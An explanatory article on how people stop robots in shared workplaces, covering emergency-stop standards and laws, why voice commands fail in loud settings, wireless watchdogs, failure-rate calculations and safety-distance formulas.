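# Human override and emergency stops for robots near people, and why voice alone fails in loud places

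## How people and robots signal each other, and what a stop is

A human override is any way for a person to stop a robot or take control of it when its program would do something else. The familiar example is the red mushroom-shaped button on a factory machine. A person can also shout, wave or press a switch on a wristband, if the robot is equipped to detect the signal. Robots can also warn people that they are coming by sounding a horn, speaking, flashing a light or making a worn device vibrate. Many places where people and robots work side by side are loud, which makes sound unreliable for both commands and warnings.

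### The robots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes many of the technical standards for robots. Its draft vocabulary, *Robotics* (2025), defines a robot as a programmed mechanism that travels, handles things or positions them with some degree of autonomy. Autonomy here means only that the robot does its task based on its current state and what it senses, without a person stepping in.

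The classic industrial robot is an arm bolted to the floor. According to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a fence or similar guarding usually keeps workers away from it. People come within its reach mainly to program or repair it. The programmer carries a teach pendant, which is a hand-held control unit, and the arm moves at no more than 250 mm per second during programming.

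Collaborative arms, or cobots, work without the fence. They are weaker and slower than traditional robots, and some stop when they touch someone, but a cobot holding a blade is still dangerous. In a 2024 European survey, 10% of respondents in industry reported cobots at their workplace, according to EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work. ISO's safety standard *Robotics* (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can only validate a whole application as collaborative, including the tool and the task.

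Some mobile robots, called driverless trucks or automated guided vehicles, follow a path set by markers or outside commands. Others find their own way and steer around obstacles. Some carry an arm on top, and some work in fleets. A stop button on a mobile robot can be hard to reach because it moves with the machine and may be on the far side of it.

Humanoid robots, which have a body, a head and limbs and move somewhat like people, are only beginning to enter factories and warehouses. According to Mint's 2026 news report *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, some now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and those that the company Agility has placed in an auto-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage.

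### Two directions of signalling

A person can send a robot a command through a physical device, by voice or by gesture. Physical devices are the oldest method, and ANSI, the US standards institute, lists wires, ropes, bars, handles and foot pedals as well as buttons. The person has to reach these devices, so voice and gesture appeal to someone whose hands are full or trapped. However, the robot then has to recognise the command through a microphone or camera and software, which can go wrong in two ways. A missed stop is a stop command on which the robot fails to act, and a false stop is a stop nobody asked for. Missed stops are the ones that injure people, but false stops also matter because workers who keep seeing a system halt for no reason may lose trust in it or look for a way around it.

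A worn device, like a voice, goes where the person goes, so they don't have to walk to a button. But it depends on a radio link and on the person wearing it.

A warning goes from the robot to the person, by horn, speech, light or vibration. A haptic signal is one the person feels on the body, usually as vibration from a worn device. A single wristband can carry signals in both directions, with a switch that sends the person's command to the robot and a small motor that vibrates to warn the person.

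Audio signals can fail in either direction, from robot to person or from person to robot. When someone shouts "stop", engineers can't make the voice louder. The microphone may be on the robot, beside motors and fans, and the software must recognize a particular word, not just detect that someone made a noise.

With an audible alarm, the source is much less of a problem because a builder can fit a louder horn. The weak point is the listener, who may be wearing earplugs, have some hearing loss, or be attending to something else. According to OSHA's technical manual, human speech lies roughly between 500 and 4,000 Hz, and noise exposure damages hearing between 3,000 and 4,000 Hz first. Years in a loud workplace can therefore damage hearing in part of the range that carries speech. NIOSH, the US research institute for occupational safety, adds that noise and hearing loss can both reduce workers'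 awareness of their surroundings. Alarms and shouted commands therefore need separate fixes, since a better microphone on the robot, for example, does not help a worker in earplugs hear an alarm.

### What a stop is

People use "stop" for several different events, and the differences decide what the robot does next.

An *emergency stop* starts with one deliberate human action, overrides every other function of the machine and holds until somebody resets it. These are the main points of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the design standard for emergency stops. The red button at the foot of an escalator is an everyday example.

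In a *protective stop*, the safety system halts the robot without any command when it detects something, such as a person crossing a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening). Lift doors that halt when a passenger breaks the beam work the same way. The robot keeps its place in its program so that it can resume afterwards. Universal Robots calls this a "safeguard stop" on its arms and lets the installer choose whether work resumes automatically or after a manual reset. A protective stop is not a human override, because the person crossing the light curtain may not have meant to stop anything or even noticed the robot.

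An *ordinary stop*, called a normal stop in the standards, is a routine end or pause of work, like pressing pause on a washing machine.

An *enabling switch* lets the robot move only while a person holds the switch. Many lawn mowers have a similar control, a bar on the handle that stops the engine when the user lets go. The robot version has three positions. The robot can move while the switch is held in the middle position, and it stops if the person releases the switch or squeezes it hard. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, a manufacturer's guide, explains that squeezing also stops the robot because some people let go in an emergency and others clench.

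Engineers also sort stops by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes the three *stop categories* for a robot arm.

- Stop category 0 removes power at once. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path on the way. Pulling the plug on an electric fan is a household equivalent, except that a fan has no brakes and its blades run down in their own time.
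- Stop category 1 uses the motors to bring the arm to rest along its path and then cuts the power. A driver who brakes to a standstill and then switches off the engine does the same.
- Stop category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on while the control system checks that the arm stays where it is. The car is now waiting at a red light with the engine running.

Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* notes that the international standard for machines' electrical equipment requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. Universal Robots uses category 1 for its emergency stop and category 2 for its safeguard stop.

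Two other grades appear in the same data sheets and are easy to confuse with these. *Performance level* (PL) grades how rarely a safety function fails dangerously, from a to e, with e the strictest. Both Universal Robots stops have PL d. "Category 3" describes a circuit in which no single fault can disable the safety function, and doesn't refer to how a robot stops.

Each of these stops is meant to put the robot in a *safe state*, in which it can no longer cause the harm in question. Standing still with the power off is often a safe state, but an arm that has pinned someone's hand against a table can keep crushing it without moving. Humanoids also need power to stay upright. If one loses power, "it can fall over and crush you", the safety engineer Michele Silva told Mint. The German company Neura Robotics says that its 176-pound humanoid will first try to recover its balance after a fault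 and, if it cannot, will collapse onto itself. ISO is preparing a standard for all robots that would topple without power, whether or not they have two legs, for publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's February 2026 report *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Until then, there is no agreed alternative to treating "power off" as the safe state for these machines.

An emergency-stop button *latches* when somebody hits it, meaning that it stays pressed in. *Reset* is the deliberate act that releases it, usually a twist or a pull, and a reset must not set the machine moving. On a gym treadmill with a safety key, for example, the belt cannot run while the key is out, and putting the key back only makes it possible to press start. IEC (2026), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electrical emergency-stop devices, covers only devices that latch mechanically.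 A voice command has no mechanical latch, so the control system has to keep the robot stopped, and a second person who arrives will see no pressed button to show that somebody wanted it stopped.

The *span of control* of an emergency-stop device is the set of machines it stops. One button may halt a single arm or a whole production line, and a person in a hurry may not know which. *Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can supervise effectively.

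### Sound, noise and masking

The *decibel* (dB) is a unit on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the sound pressure by the same factor. A sound's level in decibels is $L = 20\log_{10}(p/p_0)$, where $p$ is its pressure and $p_0$ is 20 micropascals, roughly the faintest sound that a young person with undamaged hearing can detect. That sound is 0 dB, and the threshold of pain, at about ten million times the pressure, is 140 dB. An increase of 10 dB means ten times the sound power. Doubling the power adds only 3 dB, so two machines of 90 dB each make about 93 dB together.

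The ear is less sensitive to low rumbles than to sounds in the middle of its range, so a meter set to *dB(A)* gives low frequencies less weight. Workplace limits normally use that setting. A NIOSH card, *General Estimates of Work-Related Noises* (2001), lists a whisper at 30 dB, normal conversation at 60 and a power lawn mower at 90. NIOSH recommends a limit of 85 dB(A) over an eight-hour shift. Its rule of thumb is that noise is probably hazardous if people must raise their voices to talk at arm's length.

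In the open, with nothing to reflect it, sound from a small source drops by 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so 90 dB at one metre becomes 84 dB at two metres and 78 dB at four. Indoors, the level falls more slowly because walls and machinery reflect the sound, but they also reflect noise from other machines, which reduces the benefit.

How well a listener can make out a voice depends on the *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), which is the level of the wanted sound minus the level of the noise, in decibels. Somebody talking at 60 dB beside a mower at 90 dB has an SNR of −30 dB, so the noise carries a thousand times the power of the voice. BATOD's *Acoustic properties of a room*, guidance from the British association of teachers of deaf children, recommends an SNR of +15 to +20 dB for those children, depending on pitch. That target is demanding because it is meant for listeners who need clear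 speech, but a worker with damaged hearing may have similar needs.

*Masking* happens when one sound hides another, as when a running shower hides a ringing phone. The *masked threshold* is the lowest level at which a signal can be heard in a given noise. Masking is strongest between sounds of similar pitch, so a single overall signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can be misleading. A high beep may be audible over a low rumble that would mask a deep horn at the same level as the beep.

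### What each kind of evidence can show

A standard records what a committee of experts agreed was good practice. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at a US automation trade association, told ZDNet Korea that standards are not law in themselves, though companies have little choice but to follow them once customers or regulators demand certification. A standard is valuable evidence because it usually draws on long experience with machines. It is weaker evidence for equipment the committee had little experience of, and it cannot show that a particular stop will work on a particular factory floor.

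Calculations can set limits, but they depend on their assumptions. The 6 dB rule, for instance, assumes open space, and real workshops depart from it. It can still show that a shout from across a loud hall has no realistic chance of reaching a microphone, but it is less reliable for predicting that a nearer shout will succeed. Similarly, fan-out estimates from supervision models depend heavily on how long the modeller assumes a robot can safely run unattended.

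In a bench test of a device such as a speech recogniser, researchers can play recorded commands at a known signal-to-noise ratio and count the missed and false stops. This gives them good control over the conditions, but it doesn't show how a person giving the command might panic, run out of breath or forget the right word. Studying that requires experiments with people, which can measure how quickly someone notices a warning or finds a button. However, laboratory volunteers usually expect something to happen and, for ethical reasons, are not in real danger.

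Incidents are more realistic evidence than experiments, but they show only what can happen, not how often. Mint mentions a humanoid that danced out of control in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. It also reports that manufacturers know of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. These reports don't give an injury rate, which would also require the number of robots in use and the hours they spend near people.

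## What standards and laws require of a human override

Most written rules on stopping machines draw on ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops. It applies to all machines, whatever their source of energy, except hand-held and hand-operated machines and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. ISO classes it as a type-B standard, which covers one safety feature across many kinds of machine. Type-A standards set out general principles, and type-C standards cover one kind of machine, such as industrial robots. A type-C standard takes precedence where it differs from the other two types. A robot designer therefore follows the robot standard first and uses ISO 13850 for anything the robot standard does not cover.

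### What an emergency stop must do

A single human action must be enough to start an emergency stop, so a control that also required confirmation or a password would not comply.

The function must be available at all times and in every operating mode, including while a technician is programming the robot. Although it has priority, it must not disable other protective functions, such as those that release a trapped person or put out a fire. Some equipment may therefore have to keep running. ISO gives the examples of brakes and magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece magnetically and could release it at speed if they lost power.

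A person must reset the stop by hand before any start command can take effect, and restarting then takes a separate action. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch manufacturer's guide that quotes many of the clauses, adds that the machine's instructions must tell users to find out why somebody pressed the button before they release it. IDEC also notes that ISO requires the reset to be intentional but does not require anything to keep one worker from resetting the machine while another is still inside the danger zone. IDEC's remedy is a button it sells, which each worker can lock with a personal padlock.

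An emergency stop does not protect against unexpected start-up, according to a note in the standard. Anyone who enters a robot cell to repair it still has to isolate the power, even after pressing the emergency stop button.

The standard also forbids designers from using an emergency stop in place of guards and other safety functions. ISO (1996) already described it as a backup for when something else had failed. Because a person has to operate the device, it "neither detects nor prevents exposure to a hazard", according to the US standard ANSI B11.19, quoted in Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* (2024). The same reasoning applies to any human override, so a manufacturer cannot leave out a fence or a light curtain on the grounds that workers can shout "stop".

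After a person presses the button, the machine must also stop in an appropriate way, without creating new hazards or requiring further action from the person. The designer chooses how hard it brakes and whether it goes through a shutdown sequence. The emergency stop function may do something other than stop the machine, such as reverse its motion, which could free a trapped hand.

The other requirement is that people should not have to think about the consequences before they press the emergency stop. This is easy to satisfy with an arm bolted to the floor but much harder with a humanoid that may fall, because the person pressing the button would first have to check who was standing next to it.

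### Buttons, ropes and portable controls

The 2006 edition of ISO 13850 listed a "mushroom-type push button". The 2015 edition widened this to any push button that the palm can easily operate, as Luiz Shida of IDEC explained to Control Design. It also allows the ropes, bars and other devices on the US list, though a foot pedal must have no protective cover. US and Canadian standards require a pull rope to have a device that detects a slack or broken rope, because a broken rope would otherwise look like one that nobody had pulled.

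The part that a person presses or pulls must be red, and any background should be yellow where practicable. ISO advises against words or symbols on either. IDEC explains that a worker who cannot read the label may hesitate, and it expects even workers who can read it to react faster to colour alone. That expectation is plausible, but IDEC gives no reaction times to support it.

Emergency stop devices belong at each operator's control station, unless the risk assessment shows that one is unnecessary there, and anywhere else the assessment calls for them, such as entrances and loading points. Hand-operated devices should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. These rules suit stationary machines better than mobile robots, which carry their stop buttons with them.

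A device must also be hard to press by accident. Designers should first try putting it away from busy routes. A protective collar around the button is a last resort because it can get in the way of a hand. The standard did not permit collars until 2015.

Portable controls have their own rules, which would matter for a stop button on a wristband. If a control can be unplugged or works by radio, at least one emergency-stop device must remain permanently available on the machine. The manufacturer must also prevent people from confusing active and inactive stop buttons. It can use a button that lights up only when active, a cover for inactive buttons, or proper storage for controls that are not in use. Someone who grabs a disconnected control in an emergency loses time and may believe the robot is about to stop.

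IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment, adds conditions on the radio link for wireless stops. Three engineers at the sensor company Sick told Control Design that the system must check the link automatically, show its status, and warn the operator before the signal becomes too weak to control the machine. If control is lost for longer than the limit set by the risk assessment, the machine must stop by itself.

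### Whether a spoken command can qualify

ISO defines an emergency-stop *device* as a "manually actuated control device". A microphone is not one, so on this wording a spoken command cannot serve as the required emergency stop, even though shouting a word is arguably a single human action.

The Sick engineers rule out touchscreens because an emergency-stop device needs *direct opening action*, in which the movement of the button forces an electrical contact apart, so no software has to interpret the press. A touchscreen cannot do this, and it may also lose power or be reprogrammed. A speech recogniser has the same three weaknesses. It would also have to meet the minimum performance level for an emergency stop, PL c.

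Other contributors to Control Design are less strict about new kinds of control. Rebecca Stephenson of the engineering firm Gray Solutions thinks touchscreen stops may be technically feasible, though their compliance may depend on factors such as reliability and visibility. Shida notes that ISO 13850 does not specify whether the operator's action must be direct, and thinks a remote function can supplement a required device but not replace it. The same reasoning would allow a voice stop on a robot that also has a red button.

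A worker who gets used to stopping a robot by voice may come to depend on it. Under the wireless rules, a radio stop has to detect that its link is failing and halt the machine. For a voice stop to be dependable in the same way, the robot would have to measure the noise around it and slow down or stop when it could no longer make out a shout. Such a robot might stand still for much of the day in a loud workshop, but without some check of this kind, a worker has no way of knowing when the voice stop has failed.

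### How the machine comes to rest

IEC 60204-1 defines the three stop categories. Whether an emergency stop should be category 0 or 1 depends on a risk assessment of the machine, according to clauses of the standard reproduced in a product manual from JVL, a motor manufacturer. Category 0, which the standard calls an uncontrolled stop, may suit a light mechanism with good brakes, while category 1 may be safer for a robot swinging a heavy part.

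Category 2 stops, which leave the power on, can suit collaborative work. OSHA describes one kind of protective stop, a monitored standstill, in which the robot halts when its sensors detect a worker and resumes automatically once the sensors show that everyone has left. Keeping the power on allows a quicker restart and reduces wear on the electrical contacts.

Europe's latest amendment, CENELEC's *EN 60204-1:2018/A1:2025* (2025), emphasises using risk assessment to decide on sounds or lights that warn people before a machine starts. It also covers the reliability of transmission in control systems that carry safety functions.

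### Industrial robots and the normal stop

ISO 10218 is the type-C standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers the finished application, including its tool, fencing and other machinery. New editions of both parts replaced the 2011 editions in 2025. According to ISO, the main changes to part 1 include clearer requirements for safety functions, a division of robots into two classes, and cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. The new edition also includes the rules for collaborative applications, previously in a separate technical specification.

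Part 1 now has separate clauses for the emergency stop, the protective stop and the normal stop. The normal stop lets workers halt a robot for lunch breaks and jammed parts without pressing the emergency stop button. The robot should be inspected after each emergency stop before anyone resets it, but workers who press the button ten times a shift will soon skip the inspection. Colleagues may also stop treating a pressed button as a sign that something is wrong.

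A voice command might be more useful as a normal stop than as an emergency stop. If the robot misses a request to pause, the worker can repeat it or walk over to the controls. But people may confuse the two uses and shout the same word when someone's hand is caught.

The standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public and where the people near the robot are working adults. It does not cover shops, hospital corridors or pavements. OSHA notes that the principles may still be useful for robots outside the standard's scope, such as those in health care and consumer products.

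### Driverless trucks, service robots and robots that balance

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including automated guided vehicles and mobile robots that find their own way. It sets requirements for the truck and the area where it runs, because a gap too narrow for a person to escape into can be as dangerous as a faulty brake. It does not cover trucks in areas open to people who are unaware of the hazards, so, like ISO 10218, it assumes that the people nearby have had some instruction, which would include where to find the stop button.

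The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants, wearable devices that assist movement, and robots that carry people. A draft revision extends this to service robots in general. The people near these robots may be children, patients or visitors who have never seen one. Many of them may still recognise a red button on a yellow background, but nobody can count on them to know a particular command word.

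All of these standards are a poor fit for robots that must actively balance. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. ZDNet Korea reported that the standard is due around May 2028. It will cover only industrial robots, so a humanoid in a home or restaurant would still need other rules.

Its drafters must reconcile two existing requirements. Categories 0 and 1 both end with the power off, and an emergency stop must not create additional hazards. A humanoid that loses power and collapses onto the person who stopped it meets the first requirement but violates the second. Category 1 may offer a solution, since it allows power until the machine comes to rest, so a robot could sit or kneel before switching off. But the robot keeps moving while it does this, and one with a damaged leg or a faulty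 balance sensor may be unable to do it. For such faults, the drafters will have to decide whether the robot should cut power and risk falling on someone nearby, or keep power and risk hurting them as it moves.

The standards differ a good deal in age, as the following table shows.

| Standard | What it covers | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850 | Emergency-stop function on all machines | 2015, under periodic review |
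| IEC 60204-1 | Electrical equipment of machines, including stop categories | 2016, amended in 2021 |
| IEC 60947-5-5 | Emergency-stop devices that latch mechanically | 2026 |
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and their applications | 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | 2023 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | 2014, with a wider revision drafted |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Draft, expected in 2028 |

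ISO (2015) was still the current edition of the general emergency-stop standard in June 2026, when its periodic review had reached the summary-report stage. It predates most of today's attempts to stop robots by voice or gesture. The newest document in the table, IEC's hardware standard *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), revises the test of whether a mechanical button's latch works properly.

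### What the requirements rest on

The standards rarely include the reasoning or data behind a requirement. The clause on mounting height, for example, has no figures for how many people of different builds could reach a button in the permitted range, or how quickly. A designer can follow the rule without knowing how much breaking it would reduce safety. This makes the standards hard to extend to new kinds of control. A voice command would have to match the success rate of the red button, but no such rate has been published.

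The rules against software-based controls are a reasonable precaution because voice stops lack the red button's long record of industrial use, but the rules are not evidence that a well-designed voice stop would fail.

Cost also limits access to the standards. The German edition of IEC 60204-1, published in June 2026 by DIN, the German standards institute, costs at least €225.36. IEC (2026) lists the complete IEC 60204 series at 2,610 Swiss francs. Large manufacturers can easily pay this, but a small workshop or a safety representative who wants to check one clause may have to rely on free previews and on guides from companies that sell the switches.

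### European Union law

In the European Union, the 2006 Machinery Directive still governs the safety of new machines in December 2026. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces it on 20 January 2027 (Cristal Standards, 2025).

The law sets out essential requirements in general terms, and manufacturers usually meet them by following a European standard. The European version of ISO 13850 supports requirement 1.2.4.3 of the directive, on emergency stops. A manufacturer that complies with it gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means that the authorities assume the machine meets the legal requirement as far as the standard covers it. Following the standard is voluntary, but it is the easiest way to bring a machine to market, because a manufacturer that chooses another design has to show that it satisfies the law.

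According to a document on the European Commission's website, the law requires an emergency stop device that people can clearly identify, see and reach quickly. The device must stop the dangerous functions as fast as possible without creating further risks. A voice command has nothing to see or reach, so a manufacturer would struggle to present it as the emergency stop under either the law or the standard.

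The new regulation keeps the requirement for emergency stops under the same number. It also requires autonomous mobile machines, where relevant, to have a supervisory function that lets a person at a distance receive information from the machine and stop it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor may be in another room and may learn of a problem later than the worker standing in the robot's path. A remote stop is therefore useful to that worker in addition to a stop within reach, but is a poor replacement for it.

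Work on the supporting standards has fallen behind. ISO 12100, the type-A standard that underlies all the others, is being revised to match the new regulation. Cristal Standards reported in December 2025 that the final draft could be ready in 2026 if all went well. The second public draft then failed its vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage*, and the working group had to go through many comments.

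Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act also requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Assigned overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This can apply to a robot when AI serves as a safety component and the machine needs an outside assessment before sale. "A similar procedure" is looser than ISO's "manually actuated" device and might include a spoken command. But the article gives the ability to stop the system to the assigned overseer, who need not be the person next to the robot.

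The Act as adopted applied these duties to AI in products such as machinery from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. Under either schedule, Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of such robots in December 2026.

### United States law

The United States has no federal workplace standard specifically for robots, according to OSHA's robotics page. General rules apply instead, including those on machine guarding, noise exposure and lockout (isolating a machine's power during repairs). States that run their own OSHA-approved programmes may set stricter requirements.

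The General Duty Clause backs up these rules by requiring employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. An OSHA presentation on citations under this clause lists a case in which a robot completed an automatic cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail. The law firm Orr & Reno warns in *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* that OSHA may also use its robot guidance when it cites employers under the lockout and machine-guarding rules.

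The US version of ISO 10218 is R15.06, whose 2025 edition adopts both parts of the new international standard. Mehta (2025) reports in *Updated standard for industrial robots covers safety offers clarification* that R15.06 is voluntary, but it falls under the General Duty Clause. An employer who ignores it may find it hard to argue that nobody in the industry recognised the hazard. In August 2026, OSHA's robotics page still listed the 2012 edition, and the robot chapter of its technical manual refers to that edition throughout.

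The manual, written mainly for inspectors, classes horns, whistles and flashing lights as "awareness devices", which employers use together with other safeguards and must judge against the level of risk. Haynes Boone's 2026 *Safe practices for robotics in the workplace* advises providing several emergency stops, all in plain view and within easy reach, so that a worker can halt the robot without entering the space where it moves.

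## Engineering analysis: from a person's action to a standstill

An emergency stop takes time, and the robot keeps moving until the stop is complete. Engineers divide the process into detection (a device turns a person's action into a signal), evaluation (a controller decides that the signal calls for a stop) and reaction (the robot comes to rest). *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to a Siemens work cell in which a Unitree G1, a small two-legged humanoid, moves one-inch cubes between two stations. The study used certified industrial parts for everything up to the robot itself, so it shows fairly precisely where established calculation methods stop working.

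### A wired stop

A small current normally flows through the red button's closed contacts. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart, and the controller stops the robot when the current is lost. A cut cable also interrupts the current, so it stops the robot instead of silently disabling the button.

The controller may be a simple safety relay or a fail-safe PLC (programmable logic controller), an industrial computer that checks itself for errors. It usually reads two separate contacts in the button and compares them. To stop the machine, it opens two contactors, heavy electrical switches wired in series in the supply to the motors. If one sticks closed, the other still cuts the power.

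*Large-Scale and Flexible Self-Powered Triboelectric Tactile Sensing Array for Sensitive Robot Skin* gives an example of the last step on an industrial arm. A 24-volt emergency-stop circuit switches the supply to the servo drive, which feeds the motor, and the motor's brake engages when the drive loses power. Manufacturers typically build the emergency stop purely from hardware, on a line separate from the motion commands, according to *Light Communication for Controlling Industrial Robots* (2022). A crashed motion program therefore cannot block it.

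Braking usually takes much longer than the electronics take to respond. Epson's *Appendix B*, part of a robot manual, plots how emergency-stop time and distance vary with speed, payload and arm extension.

A robot's safety settings also limit how long it can take to stop and how far it can move while stopping. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on a Universal Robots UR10e arm. The arm's least restrictive preset allows a stop to take 1 second and cover 2 metres, while the second most restrictive allows 0.3 seconds and 0.3 metres. Changing the preset may therefore change how far away people need to stand.

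### A wireless stop and its watchdog

A radio stop relies on sending a message rather than interrupting a current. If no stop message arrives, either nobody has pressed the button or the message got lost. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a robot that went out of range just before the stop command would have reached it, so its motor controller kept carrying out the last command it had received.

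The remedy is a *watchdog*, a timer that stops the robot unless new messages keep arriving. The sender transmits continually, even when nothing has changed, and each message restarts the timer. The *Field Notes* team put its watchdog on the motor controller board and set it to 1 second.

*Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a remote stop, built from about €83 of parts, for a tracked rescue robot. The handset sends its state 20 times a second over two short-range radio systems and about nine times a second over a third, LoRa. If the robot receives nothing over any of the three for 300 milliseconds, it cuts power to its motors.

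The team switched the stop on and off 1,000 times in each of five settings. The delay averaged 8 ms at 12 metres with a clear line of sight. It averaged 33 ms through a stone wall, with a worst case of 128 ms. The worst case with LoRa alone was 268 ms. These figures cover the radio and the power switch but not the time the robot needs to come to rest. The team timed the release of the stop instead of its activation because the voltage drains slowly after a stop, which would have made the measurement less precise.

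The watchdog's time limit determines how far a robot can travel after the link fails. At 1.5 m/s, a robot covers 1.5 metres in 1 second and 45 cm in 300 ms. Industrial safety links have much shorter limits. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) gives a message interval of 4 to 8 ms and a typical watchdog limit below 30 ms. The same robot would travel less than 5 cm in that time.

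With a short time limit, brief interference can cause a false stop. *Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation* (2023) describes a competition in which a remotely operated robot's arms paused whenever their commands arrived more than 100 ms late. This happened seven times on qualification day. The team then began sending the arm commands redundantly, and the number of pauses fell to two on the next competition day and one on the day after. Sending duplicates is safer than lengthening the time limit because the robot still stops as quickly when the link really fails.

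When several robots share a space, a handset with a working link may still control a different robot from the one in front of the person.

### How often the chain fails dangerously

Engineers also have to estimate how often a stop will fail to work, using the *probability of dangerous failure per hour*, or PFH<sub>D</sub>. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the stop unable to work. A fault that halts the robot for no reason is a nuisance but doesn't count as dangerous.

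The performance levels are ranges of this number. PL e requires a value below 10⁻⁷ per hour, PL d below 10⁻⁶ per hour, and PL c, the minimum for an emergency stop, below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Ding and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a Siemens reference design for a wired emergency stop.

| Step | Parts | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
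| Evaluation | Fail-safe controller with input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Whole chain | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ |

The values add up because a dangerous failure at any step disables the whole chain. The total comfortably meets PL e and corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or 15,500 years, of continuous running. A company running 1,000 such chains around the clock would expect one dangerous failure roughly every 15 years.

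Engineers calculate the 15,500-year figure from how long the parts last, the share of dangerous faults the system detects by itself (at least 99% in the reference design) and how likely it is that one cause will disable both channels. The result also depends on the method. Under a parallel standard, IEC 62061, the same two contactors are rated at 7.30 × 10⁻⁹, five times as high, and the whole chain at 1.24 × 10⁻⁸. Both totals are low enough for the top grade, so the difference has no practical effect here, but it shows that three significant figures overstate the precision of these estimates.

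PFH<sub>D</sub> covers only equipment failures, so it excludes cases where a person doesn't notice the robot or can't reach the button.

### How far away the danger must be

Even a reliable stop needs enough distance in which to work. ISO 13855 sets out how to calculate the distance between a safeguard, such as a light curtain, and the hazard behind it. Ding and colleagues use the standard's older formula:

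$$S = K \cdot T + C$$

$S$ is the minimum distance, $K$ is the person's approach speed, and $T$ is the time from detection to standstill. $K$ is 1,600 mm/s for a walking person and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand or arm. $C$ allows for how far part of the body can get through the curtain before it is detected. It equals $8(d - 14)$ millimetres, with a minimum of zero, where $d$ is the size in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects.

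In the humanoid cell, $T$ is the sum of these times:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| Controller's input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Controller runs its safety program | 15–40 ms |
| Radio message travels to the robot | 30–39 ms, with a watchdog limit of 192 ms |
| Robot's computer receives the message | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a stable stand | 300–1,000 ms |

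The study gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of which is the robot's stopping time. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76 metres in that time. $C$ is added to this distance, and would be 128 mm for a light curtain that detects 30 mm objects.

The cell measures only 3 by 1.5 metres. No point inside it would be far enough from a light curtain along one of the long sides, so the curtain would have to stand some distance outside the cell.

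The 1.1 seconds is also slightly optimistic because it includes only the 39 ms the team measured for the radio message. If the message took the full 192 ms the watchdog allows, the total would be about 1.27 seconds and the distance about 2.04 metres.

The robot may also be walking towards the person. At 0.5 m/s, it could cover up to another 0.55 metres in 1.1 seconds. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the new basic formula in the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 as $S = K \cdot T + D_{DS} + Z$, where $D_{DS}$ covers reaching past the safeguard and $Z$ covers such things as measurement error and brakes that weaken with age. For a moving machine, the standard accounts for this movement with a further term that adds the distance the hazard travels. Engineers who measure $T$ must use the longest of ten measurements.

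These distances assume that people walk or reach. According to ISO, the 2010 edition did not consider running, jumping or falling, so someone who trips through a light curtain may get to the hazard sooner than the formula allows for.

### When a person has to press the button

For a light curtain, the time to a standstill is counted from when someone crosses the beam. An emergency stop relies on a person to notice the danger and reach the button before the equipment can respond, so its time is counted from when the danger appears.

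Suppose a mobile robot is moving towards a worker at 1.5 m/s. The worker takes 1 second to notice and 1.5 seconds to reach a button, and the system takes 0.3 seconds to respond. The robot then covers

$$1.5 \times (1 + 1.5 + 0.3) = 4.2 \text{ metres}$$

before it even begins to brake. If it slows steadily over the following second, it needs another 0.75 metres.

These times are assumptions, and people can be much faster in good conditions. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) found that people needed 0.11 to 0.17 seconds to move a hand to a stop button on a control unit they were already holding.

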